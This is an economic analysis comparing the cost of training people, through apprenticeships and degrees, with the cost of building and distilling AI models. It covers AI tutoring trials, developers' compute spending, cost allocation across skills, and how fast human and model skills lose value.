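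On this account, Germany's job protection and collective agreements keep workers from changing jobs often, so firms can keep former apprentices while paying them a little less than their work is worth. American workers change jobs more often, and their employers train less. Swiss workers also change jobs readily, so Swiss firms make sure apprentices cover their costs during training. Gehret and colleagues cite some support for this from Germany, where firms gave apprentices more productive work after the country loosened its labour market rules from 2003.

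A German firm can recover its loss on an apprentice fairly easily if the apprentice stays. Hiring a skilled worker from outside costs the firm €13,689 on average, including the time it takes to show the newcomer the job and the newcomer's slow start. Keeping an apprentice saves that money, which leaves about €9,300 of the €23,000 loss to recover. Ignoring interest, the firm can recover this over five years of 1,600 hours each by paying the worker only €1.16 an hour less than the value of their output. If one of every two apprentices leaves, the firm has to recover the loss on both from the one who stays, and the gap rises to about €4 an hour. Hiring costs also vary widely. Half of firms have hiring costs below €5,700, and they save much less by training their own staff.

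Hiring costs have risen by 65% since 2012/13, while the net cost of training has risen by 28%. That may be one reason almost three quarters of German training firms now want to keep every apprentice they can, compared with about half in 2007.

The American evidence is thinner. Employers there can register an apprenticeship with the federal Department of Labor or a state agency, which sets standards for it. In 2016 the Department of Commerce and Case Western Reserve University published case studies of 13 businesses, whose costs ranged from under $25,000 to $250,000 per apprentice. A 2022 evaluation of registered programmes by Abt Associates and the Urban Institute put the median employer's return at about 44%, or $1.44 back for each dollar spent. That return includes output in the years after training and employers' own estimates of benefits such as lower staff turnover. The estimate comes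 from only a few dozen employers, all of whom had joined a federally funded scheme, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary American firm would earn.

### When software does the beginner's work

An apprentice's simple tasks are worth €7,045 a year to a German firm. If software did all of them and the apprentice spent the time idle, the firm's annual net cost per apprentice would rise from €8,086 to €15,131. In the same case, Swiss firms' average gain of 4,542 francs would become a loss of 7,460 francs.

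That is the worst case. German apprentices spend about 38 days a year on simple tasks and 65 on skilled ones, and a day of their skilled work is worth about €164. Moving the 38 days to skilled work would replace about €6,200 of the €7,045, so the loss depends mostly on whether beginners can go straight to harder work. But the €164 is an average over the whole apprenticeship, and a day of skilled work by a first-year apprentice with a p of around 30% would be worth much less. Many of the simple tasks in these surveys, such as cleaning machines, are also ones a language model can't do. The threat is greater in offices, where a beginner's work is often drafting, checking and filing.

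Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's 2017 model of apprenticeship shows why the novice's output matters so much. An expert can teach a general skill to a novice who has no money for lessons and works in exchange for training. The novice can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. To simplify the algebra, suppose that careers never end and that the novice earns nothing until the apprenticeship finishes at time T. A fully trained worker produces 1 unit of output a year, the novice produces y(t) at time t, and the interest rate is r.

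Leaving at time t is worth y(t)/r to the novice. Staying is worth e^(−r(T−t))/r, since full earnings start only at T. The expert wants as much output as possible without making it worthwhile to leave, and so teaches just fast enough that the two are equal:

y(t) = e^(−r(T−t))

The expert's return is the present value of the novice's output, T × e^(−rT), where T is the length of the apprenticeship in years and r is the interest rate. It is highest when T = 1/r. At 10% interest, the apprenticeship lasts ten years and the expert's return is worth about 3.7 years of a trained worker's output. On the first day, the expert teaches the novice enough to produce 1/e, or 37%, of full output. The teaching could take less than ten years, but the expert prolongs it because a novice with nothing left to learn has no reason to stay.

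Garicano and Rayo extended the model to AI in 2025. A simple version of the calculation shows the two forces at work. Suppose AI can do tasks worth a for almost nothing, and a fully trained person using AI produces b. The novice is now worth only what they add beyond a, and the expert's return becomes

(b − a) / (e × r)

If AI does the easier half of the work but doesn't raise a trained person's output (a = 0.5, b = 1), the return halves to about 1.8 years of output. The novice also has to reach 68% of full output on the first day, instead of 37%. If teaching takes up two years of the expert's output, an apprenticeship that was worthwhile without AI no longer is. But if AI also raises a trained person's output to 1.5, the return goes back to 3.7 years. Apprenticeship remains worthwhile if AI adds at least as much to the value of mastery as it takes away from beginners' work.

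This model covers one expert and one novice. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models a whole economy, in which technology changes which novices work under which experts, and therefore how much tacit knowledge (practical knowledge that is hard to write down) reaches the next generation. Automating early-career work can then raise output today but slow growth later. An expert who replaces a trainee with software keeps the saving, but part of the loss falls on people who would have learned from that trainee twenty years later. No firm's accounts include that loss, so the surveys would miss it even if every manager answered accurately.

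### When teaching gets cheaper

AI can also reduce the cost of teaching. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI and human tutors using the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses. Handshake AI, which employs the researchers, funded the trial and recruited the students through its platform.

The analysis covers 2,383 people. Each took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent an hour in one of three groups, and then took a second test of matched difficulty. Most students typed messages to one of 13 AI tutors, which were general-purpose models given short instructions. Some had a live video lesson with an experienced GRE tutor, and a control group watched unrelated videos. About half took the two tests in the opposite order, so that an easier second test wouldn't look like learning.

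Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than the control group, which is between one and a half and two extra correct answers. They did 0.6 points worse than students with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 points worse to 1.0 better. Northcutt and colleagues call this equivalent because the whole interval lies within a margin of 4.1 points either way. That margin is generous, since the tutoring added only about six points. The interval is more informative, and it is consistent with AI tutors being up to a third less effective than human tutors, or slightly better. The result held for mathematics but not for verbal reasoning alone. The data on human tutors come from 140 sessions, with nine tutors in each subject.

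The cost difference is much clearer. The cheapest AI tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost 6.7 cents in computing per session, and the most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $21.24. Northcutt and colleagues priced a human tutor at $75 an hour. Per percentage point gained, Gemma cost about half a cent and the human tutor $4.81, a ratio of 918 to 1. These figures are based on the entire improvement between the two tests, including any that students might have made without a tutor. Counting only the points added by tutoring would more than double both costs per point. It would also lower the ratio, because Gemma's students improved less than the human tutors' students, though it would still be several hundred to one.

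The cost ratio shrinks quickly once it includes the learner's time. At $15 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for a student's forgone earnings, an hour of tutoring costs $90 with a human and about $15 with Gemma. A sixfold saving is still large, but most of the remaining cost is the learner's time, which a cheaper tutor can reduce only by teaching faster.

The trial provides little evidence about skill at work. Students took the second test straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. No group practised GRE questions without a tutor, so some of the gain may have come from the practice and not from the tutor. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier trial, in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than a class did, but were also tested only right after the lessons. The GRE also has short questions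 with known answers, whereas an electrician has to find out what is wrong with a building and an accountant has to notice that a client's figures don't make sense.

How learners use the software also matters. Northcutt and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved pupils' results in mathematics practice but lowered their scores once they had to work alone. Another experiment found better test scores after AI-assisted study. The StudentBench tutors set practice problems and helped students with their mistakes, which is closer to teaching than to doing the work for them.

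An AI tutor could save an apprentice's employer at most the cost of the trainers' time, which is €6,471 a year in Germany and 11,847 francs in Switzerland. The simple tasks that software might take away from apprentices are worth slightly more, at €7,045 and 12,002 francs. An employer who lost all of those tasks would not quite break even by replacing every hour of trainers' time. Replacing every hour is also unlikely, since trainers keep apprentices safe, show them how to handle tools and check their work.

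AI could help more by making apprentices better at skilled tasks sooner. A 10% rise in the value of that work is worth about €1,065 a year in Germany and 2,000 francs in Switzerland. But an employer can't easily tell whether the apprentice has improved or the software is doing the work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds this ambiguity in learners' practice records, because people can use the same tool either to learn or to avoid learning. Medical educators have begun to call it "never-skilling" when trainees rely on AI from the start and never acquire the skill. Experienced people can lose skill too. After hospitals introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%.

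## Adding up the cost of building an AI model

Researchers can estimate what a Swiss apprentice costs because they survey thousands of firms. Nobody runs such a survey of AI developers, and most developers publish little about their costs. People instead cite the cost of the final training run, which outsiders can estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. That run usually accounts for a small part of what the developer spent.

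### What a developer pays for

| Component | What the money buys | How often someone pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Chip time | Once per base model, which may serve several products |
| Experiments and failed runs | Chip time | Continuously, by the developer, for the benefit of later models too |
| Post-training | Chip time, practice tasks, grading | Once per model version |
| Data and experts | Text, worked examples, marking guides | Mostly once per developer, for each new skill |
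| Staff | Researchers, engineers, everyone else | Continuously, by the developer |
| Fine-tuning for one skill | Examples and a little chip time | Once per customer, and again when the customer changes models |

A model starts pretraining with random weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. It predicts the next piece of a text, the training software nudges the weights to make the right answer more likely, and this repeats over trillions of pieces. Nearly all the cost is chip time:

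cost of a run = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, 246 million chip-hours and $490 million, work out to about $2 per chip-hour. A developer pays for a training run once but may sell the resulting model in more than one form. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards and in who may use them, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Assigning the full cost of the run to both products would count it twice.

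Before committing that much money, researchers try out designs and data mixtures on smaller models. Some large runs also fail, because the hardware breaks or the finished model isn't good enough to release. Most of what the researchers learn carries over to later models, so this spending is mainly a general cost of being a developer. Some of the work, such as finding the right settings for a run of a particular size, serves only one model.

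A newly pretrained model continues text and is not much use for skilled work. In post-training, the developer trains it on good answers, then has it attempt large numbers of tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer has to repeat this for each new base model but can reuse the tasks and scoring rules.

Text from the web is cheap to copy but can become expensive later. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, a cost that can't be assigned to any single model. Developers also pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write tasks, model answers and marking guides. Developers can use a good set of these to train several generations of models, until the models do so well on it that further training on it no longer improves them.

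Staff costs are hard to divide among a company's activities. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). That total covers people who sell the models as well as people who build them. Stock-based pay uses no company cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' ownership, so it belongs in any estimate of the cost of building a model.

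Fine-tuning is the one component that a customer often pays for directly. Suppose an insurer wants a model to write claims letters the way the company does, and staff spend half an hour on each of 2,000 example letters. At $50 an hour, the examples cost $50,000, while the chip time might cost a few hundred dollars. If the insurer moves to a newer model, it has to repeat the fine-tuning but can reuse the letters.

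### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of people mistaking the cost of a final training run for the whole cost of a model involves DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. About 96% of those hours went to pretraining. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

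DeepSeek disclosed that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also omitted the costs of staff and acquiring data. Charging rent for chips that DeepSeek ran in its own cluster is reasonable, since rent spreads the purchase price over the hours of use, but it assumes that the chips are busy the rest of the time.

DeepSeek published R1's own cost in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, and it was only $294,000. This is the cost of turning V3 into R1, so it starts where the earlier figure stops. The two together come to $5.87 million, still without the experiments. (DeepSeek mentioned that it had used older chips for preparatory work on smaller models.)

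The $5.6 million figure understates the cost of V3, but some corrections overstated it. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Those servers last for years and do many things besides training V3, so only part of the $1.6 billion belongs in the cost of V3.

### How much the experiments add

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares spending on research compute with the cost of final training runs at two American developers. Its figures for research compute in 2025, $8.3 billion for OpenAI and $4.1 billion for Anthropic, come from Epoch AI's compilation of company statements and press reports. Each figure is more than ten times the estimated cost of the final runs for the versions the company released that year, which puts those runs at less than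 $830 million in total for OpenAI and less than $410 million for Anthropic.

Most of the estimates for individual runs are low-confidence. Where Epoch AI had estimated a run's compute but not its cost, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the compute by its typical price that year. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of two, which wouldn't be surprising, the research compute would still cost five times as much as the final runs.

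Timing is also a problem, and probably a bigger one. Much of the research in 2025 was for models released in 2026, while much of the work behind the 2025 models was done in 2024, when budgets were smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments or on models it never released, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. By the growth rate that Zhang and colleagues use, Anthropic's research compute in 2025 was about 2.7 times its 2024 level. Comparing the 2025 releases with 2024 research lowers a ratio of ten to about six for OpenAI and a little under four for Anthropic, so "several times the final run" is a safer summary than "ten times".

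Research spending is harder to assign to a particular version. Zhang and colleagues divide it into a share that builds the versions on sale and a share that builds ability the developer carries into later ones. The division matters because versions lose value much faster than that ability does. No developer discloses the split, so Zhang and colleagues try values from 10% to 100% for the first share. For Anthropic's $4.1 billion, that puts the cost of the 2025 versions between $410 million and $4.1 billion. The leading developers release four to six versions a year. Assuming five, the average version cost between $82 million and $820 million in research compute.

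### What the laboratories spend

The table compares the 2025 figures for two American developers with those for MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Millions of dollars | Research compute | Inference compute | Staff and everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8,300 | 8,000 | 17,700 | 34,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 9,700 |
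| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 314 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 312 |

Epoch AI assembled the last three rows. The Anthropic row is based on press reports, and the Chinese rows are based on the share-sale documents. The OpenAI row combines the compute figures that Zhang and colleagues use with the total from the company's audited accounts. OpenAI has not filed those accounts with a regulator. The writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

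The OpenAI compute figures are fairly consistent with testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, as Epoch AI reports. That implies about $16.7 billion for 2025, close to the $16.3 billion total of the two compute columns. Of the $8 billion for inference, $4.5 billion went to serving paying users and $3.5 billion to serving free users. The $3.5 billion is neither a training cost nor a cost of anyone's paid task, though paying customers or investors have to cover it.

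In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, so there is now better evidence of its costs than press reports. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). An amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, more than in the previous six months. Total operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), of which compute and infrastructure made up about 56% and personnel about 10%. These interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*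 (2026), filed on 17 November, is the best starting point for the latest numbers.

The filings also give some support to the 2025 row. Anthropic reported $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. The press-based total of $6.8 billion would require about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which falls between the $2.0 billion of the previous quarter and the roughly $3.4 billion of the next.

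Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's at threefold. Even a year-old cost estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the next model will cost.

Part of the recent jump comes from the price of compute rather than its quantity. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The same training run can thus cost more or less depending on when the developer booked the chips. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with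 the chip company Broadcom, and accountants treat such leases more like investments. Reported compute expense could therefore change even if Anthropic does the same amount of training.

### Do the filings separate training from inference?

The "compute and infrastructure" expense that Anthropic reports combines the costs of training, experiments and serving customers. Sacra warns that dividing revenue by this expense does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require more disclosure. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and developers bill for) its models handle for customers, or what each token costs the company.

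We can still put some limits on the split. In its 2025 row, Epoch AI assumes a gross margin of 40%, so that serving customers took 60% of revenue. At that margin, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion of the $16.286 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. That is more than the entire $8.945 billion compute line, so the margin must have risen, though it is less clear by how much. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, an article in The Information about the October filing, gives a figure of 85% in its headline. If that is the margin on serving paying customers, inference for them cost about $2.4 billion in the half-year, and the other $6.5 billion, or 73% of the line, went on research, free users and everything else. If the 85% measures something narrower, such as sales to one kind of customer, the research share is smaller.

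Dividing total compute spending by the number of tasks would count the training of future models as part of the cost of today's tasks.

### One model, thousands of occupations

Even if we knew exactly what a model cost to build, we wouldn't know the cost of training an AI lawyer, because the same model also writes software, translates menus and helps children with homework. Economists call this a joint cost. The textbook example is raising a sheep, which yields both wool and mutton, so no study can determine how much of the cost of feeding it belongs to the wool.

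One solution is to divide the cost by use:

charge to a skill = total cost × (use of that skill ÷ all use)

Few data exist on how AI use divides among kinds of work. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, sorts requests into twelve uses. Programming accounts for half of the classified tokens and technology for a fifth. Dividing Anthropic's 2025 research compute in the same proportions would assign about $2 billion to programming. If legal work were 2% of use, its share would be $82 million. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who like to switch between models. Zhang and colleagues note that the data leave out large enterprises with negotiated contracts and people using AI companies' own consumer products. Most lawyers are probably in those two groups.

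The unit of use matters even more. Imagine a model that does a million programming jobs of 500,000 tokens each and answers a million legal questions of 5,000 tokens each. Law is half of its work by number of jobs but about 1% by tokens, so if the model cost $1 billion to train, the AI lawyer's share is either $500 million or $10 million. Revenue is probably a better basis than either, since it reflects what customers think the work is worth, but no basis fixes the main weakness of the method. If programmers double their use next year, the cost of the AI lawyer falls, although nothing about legal work has changed. And a developer that dropped legal work would save almost none of the cost the formula assigns to it.

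The alternative is to ask what the skill adds:

charge to a skill = cost of the model with the skill − cost of the same model without it

Under the avoidable-cost test, the cost of building an AI model for law is mostly the cost of expert data and the post-training that uses it. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce such data, put its average pay at about $85 an hour in late 2025. A hundred lawyers working 500 hours each at that rate would cost $4.25 million, before the recruiter's fee and the chip time. If a task with a model answer and a marking guide takes ten hours to write, they could write 5,000 tasks in that time.

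Developers' planned spending suggests a larger figure, though not by orders of magnitude. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on data, including payments to human experts, and about $8 billion a year by 2030. Divided evenly among 40 occupations, $1 billion is $25 million for each. Programming surely takes far more than an equal share, and some of the money buys general improvements that help in every occupation.

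The extra costs of adding each skill sum to less than the total cost of the model. If a general model costs $1 billion and each of 40 skills adds $25 million, the skills add $1 billion and the total is $2 billion. The other $1 billion is the cost of the general model, which all the skills share. Telephone companies had the same problem dividing the cost of wires that carried both local and long-distance calls. In 1975, the economist Gerald Faulhaber proposed a test for them, under which a company should collect from each service at least the extra cost of adding it, and no more than the service would cost on its own. If law is one of the 40 skills, its share should be between $25 million and $1.025 billion. That range is wide, but it may not be possible to justify a narrower one.

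Which method to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to add legal skills to a model it will build anyway should use the extra cost. An investor deciding whether the whole enterprise is profitable should ignore the allocation and compare total revenue with total cost. Someone comparing an AI lawyer with a human one has to count costs the same way for both. The graduate's training cost of about $286,000 left out thirteen years of school because governments would have paid for those anyway. Comparing that figure with a share of pretraining would therefore include the cost of general education for the model but not for the person. The extra cost of the legal skill is a closer match for the cost of a law degree, as long as the developer would build the general model anyway. This no longer holds if the developer builds its next model because of demand from legal customers,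 or from professional customers as a group.

### Passing a skill to a cheaper model

Once one model has a skill, giving it to another can cost very little. The older way to do this is to fine-tune a small model on a large one's answers, which requires access to the small model's weights. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, did it without changing any weights. Their method has four steps:

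1. A strong model (the teacher) and a cheaper one (the student) each attempt the same tasks. The researchers used 99 spreadsheet tasks, 57 text-based household games and 100 chess puzzles.
2. Another model compares the two attempts at each task and writes at most three lessons about what the student should do differently or keep doing. It has no answer key.
3. The lessons go through a process of merging and tidying that turns them into a single document.
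4. The student reads the document before each new task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 25.3% alone and 69.7% with the document on 200 spreadsheet tasks not used to write it. Its teacher, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 78.5%, so the document closed 83% of the gap. Terra cost 8.3 times as much per task as Luna with the document, and 5.7 times as much on the household games. The method did better than a single round of fine-tuning on the same examples and about as well as several rounds. It helped less in chess, where Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 went from 41.2% to 52.5% and its teacher scored 56.2%.

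For the spreadsheets, the one-time work consists of 99 attempts by each model, 99 comparisons, up to 297 lessons to process, and some merging. Suppose a Terra task costs 50 cents and each of the roughly 400 steps after the attempts also costs 50 cents, which may well be too high. The attempts then cost about $55 and the rest about $200. Each task that moves from Terra to Luna saves 44 cents, so the document pays for itself after about 600 tasks. Even if these guesses are ten times too low, the document would cost thousands of dollars, whereas a developer's expert data for one occupation costs millions.

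This cost covers passing on a skill but not creating it. In the spreadsheet and household tests, Yuan and colleagues gave the teacher a skill document to make it clearly better than the students. They removed that text from the records before the comparison, but the student still learned indirectly from instructions that somebody had already prepared. In chess, the teachers had no such document, and the gaps between teacher and student were smaller to begin with.

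A company using the method would also want to check whether it had worked. Yuan and colleagues could use benchmarks with known answers, but an insurer or a law firm would have to make its own test. A test of 200 tasks, with two hours of an expert's time for each at $85 an hour, would cost $34,000, more than a hundred times the estimated cost of producing the document.

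## Spreading the training cost over the work it yields

Real skills lose value gradually, but the annuity formula gives a skill the same value every year until it becomes worthless. Skills can fade from lack of use, as a language does when someone stops speaking it, or go out of date while their owner is as capable as ever. Both can happen to people's skills, but a model's skills can only go out of date, because its weights stay the same after release.

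If a skill loses a share d of its value every year, the early years should carry more of the cost than the late ones:

first-year charge = K × (r + d) / (1 − ((1 − d)/(1 + r))^T)

Each year's charge is then smaller than the previous year's by the share d. When d is zero, this is the annuity formula, and the $286,000 American degree costs $9.25 an hour over 40 years at 5% interest. If the degree loses 1% of its value a year, the charge starts at $10.53 an hour and ends at $7.12. If it loses 4.3% a year, the charge starts at $15.15 and ends at $2.73.

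### How fast people's skills date

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared American job ads from 2007 and 2019 placed by the same employer for the same kind of job in the same city. About 29% of the 2019 ads asked for at least one new skill, defined as one that was absent in 2007 or at least 20 times as common in 2019. The share was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs and under 20% for jobs in education and law. About 16% of the 2007 ads for computer and mathematical jobs asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, a program for web animation.

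Workers can learn replacements, so careers are a race between learning and obsolescence. In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's pay in year t of a career is

pay = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1)

Suppose a worker leaves school with 100 units of skill, learns 5 more each year on the job, and is paid a fixed amount per unit. If 1% of the job's tasks are new each year, the worker earns 64% more after twenty years than at the start. If 3% are new each year, the gain is only 9%.

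Pay data fit this pattern. Early in their careers, American graduates in computer science and engineering earn about 45% more than graduates in other subjects, but by age 50 the gap is 33%. For business graduates, the gap falls from about 38% to 20%. These figures group people by degree rather than current job, and many technical graduates leave technical jobs as they get older.

A technical graduate's earnings advantage can shrink as a percentage while growing in dollars. If other graduates earned $50,000 at 24 and $90,000 at 50, the advantage would fall from 45% to 33% but grow from $22,500 to $29,700. Spreading the cost of a technical degree evenly over a career is therefore not obviously wrong, even in a field where nearly half the advertised jobs require new skills.

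Job ads probably miss some of the change in skills in licensed professions, since a hospital needn't ask for skills that every medical school now teaches. The ads also stop in 2019, before language models could write useful software. If AI made a $286,000 degree worthless after ten years, the charge for the degree would be $20.58 for every hour worked over those ten years.

### Breaks from work and the cost of keeping up

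Older adults score worse than younger ones on tests of reading and arithmetic, which makes it look as though skills start to decline by the thirties. But older people also went to different schools. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2024), in *Age and Cognitive Skills*, got around this with 3,263 German adults who took the same tests twice, about three and a half years apart. After a correction for measurement error, average scores rose into the forties. Literacy then slipped slightly and numeracy fell more. People who used these skills more than average, at work and at home, showed no decline at any age. (Use may not be the cause, since people who stay sharp may also choose to read more.)

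The loss of unused skills is harder to measure, because weaker workers tend to spend longer out of work anyway. Greece's system for hiring teachers let researchers avoid this problem. Until 2011, education graduates there were entitled to a public teaching post but had to wait for one, and were hired in order of their degree date. Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2020), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, compared teachers who had graduated in the same month but waited for different lengths of time. Each extra year without a formal job lowered their students' test scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. They estimated that teaching skill decays by 4.3% a year and that a year of experience adds 6.8%, so a teacher in steady work gains a little over 2% a year.

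That estimate covers inexperienced teachers. The estimated decay rate for more experienced teachers was 17.2%, but those data are noisier. The rates economists use in other models range from 1.4% for a spell out of work to 31% for office workers who change industry, partly because they describe different things.

In *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, by contrast, Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2025) tracked unemployed German workers and found no decline in a wide range of general cognitive and noncognitive skills, though people who were out of work longer earned less when they returned. American data showed the same. This is compatible with the earlier finding if general abilities survive a break while practised ones, such as explaining algebra to a class, decline. Lower pay after a break is weak evidence of lost skill, since employers may be wary of the gap.

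A break also raises the hourly charge even if no skill is lost, and an early break raises it more than a late one. Someone who takes the last five of the 40 years off spreads the $286,000 over 35 years, at $9.70 an hour. Taking the first five years off instead raises the charge to $12.38, because interest builds up before any work repays it. If skill fades by 4.3% a year, the graduate would also start work with only about 80% of it.

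If an accountant paid $40 an hour spends 5% of paid hours keeping up with new rules and software, each remaining hour costs the employer about $2.11 more, a modest increase. The evidence on people suggests that a few hours of learning a month, plus the work itself, are enough to keep most skills useful for decades.

### How a model loses its market

Developers don't have to publish what each of their models earns, so Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace from archived copies of the site. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They calculated each version's share of all paid revenue in a week and tracked it from the fourth week after launch, when customers had had some time to adopt the version.

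The typical frontier version, one whose benchmark ability put it in the top tenth of the market on release, lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and about 96% within a year.

Zhang and colleagues state their rates in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of a quantity. A fall of x log points multiplies the quantity by e^(−x). A fall of 0.1 is therefore close to 10%, a fall of 0.7 is about half, and a fall of 3.2, their central estimate for a version's first year, leaves 4%. Log points are convenient because they add up. A loss of 0.07 a week is 3.6 a year, whereas 52 weekly losses of 7% obviously don't make 364%. (Some economists use the same name for a hundredth of this unit.)

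When total sales are growing, a version's revenue in dollars falls more slowly than its share of revenue. OpenRouter's paid sales grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less in dollars than in its fourth week. If OpenRouter's sales had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the fall in dollars would have been 67% to 78%.

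To find out who takes the lost share, Zhang and colleagues used a comparison group of versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed. Those versions don't improve, so when their combined share falls, something else on the market must have become more attractive, and the weekly data show which products gained. Newer versions from rival developers gained about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions gained between a tenth and a third. Price changes accounted for almost none of the loss.

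The four-fifths figure comes from only 28 versions, with a 95% interval of 63% to 112%. The figure can exceed 100% because other factors sometimes work in the old version's favour. It drops to 53% if the comparison versions must be at least a year old. There are also conspicuous exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks, just after Anthropic released its successor.

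The rate of loss depends on how much customers care about ability and how fast rivals improve:

yearly loss of share = sensitivity to ability × (1 − the version's own share) × rivals' yearly improvement

Zhang and colleagues measure ability in standard deviations across the models on sale. An advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about fifteen, which makes the sensitivity 2.74. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and an average frontier version has 1.6% of the market. With these values, the formula gives 2.78 log points, close to the 2.56 they measured for all the share lost to other products. The 96% therefore depends on the current pace of progress. At half that pace, a version would lose about 75% of its share in a year.

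The rate of decline also varies by kind of work. A frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming, 22 weeks in legal work and 38 weeks in health. In translation, its share doesn't fall over the first year, and versions more than a year old still handle 12% of the work, compared with 0.2% in programming. Programming dominates the overall rate, so using that rate for an AI translator would spread its training cost over far too short a period.

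### What a falling share does not measure

A model version that has lost 96% of its share still answers questions as well as it did at release. Most buyers on OpenRouter have left it because something better or cheaper has arrived. A company satisfied with how a model sorts its invoices loses nothing when a rival developer releases a better one.

That company can use the model only until the developer stops serving it. Zhang and colleagues collected the published retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found a median service life of 16 months, ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Developers give notice after a median of 11 months, when the version has about 2.5% of its peak share. Anyone who needs a model for longer can choose one with published weights and run it on their own or rented machines for as long as they like.

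Suppose a company spends $20,000 each time it moves to a new version and checks that it works. Adopting a version on release and keeping it for 16 months costs $15,000 a year. Adopting it four months late leaves 12 months of use, which raises the cost to $20,000 a year. Moving every 12 weeks to stay at the frontier costs nearly $87,000 a year.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line in a program. The users missing from its data include large enterprises with tested systems, which take longer to switch, and people using the AI companies' own consumer apps, which usually move everyone to the new model on release day. The 96% is therefore best read as the loss among buyers who can easily leave, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the rest.

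### Versions and the ability to make the next one

After developing a model, a company also has data, methods, software and pretrained models to build on. Zhang and colleagues treat these as a separate asset that the developer carries forward. A film studio similarly keeps its crew, equipment and sets after a film leaves the cinemas.

They estimated how fast this second asset loses value from 47 occasions when a release improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. The gain averaged 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Their different calculations put the rate of loss at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39% to 50%. This estimate is much rougher than the one for versions, with a 90% interval of 0.17 to 1.42 for the main set of occasions.

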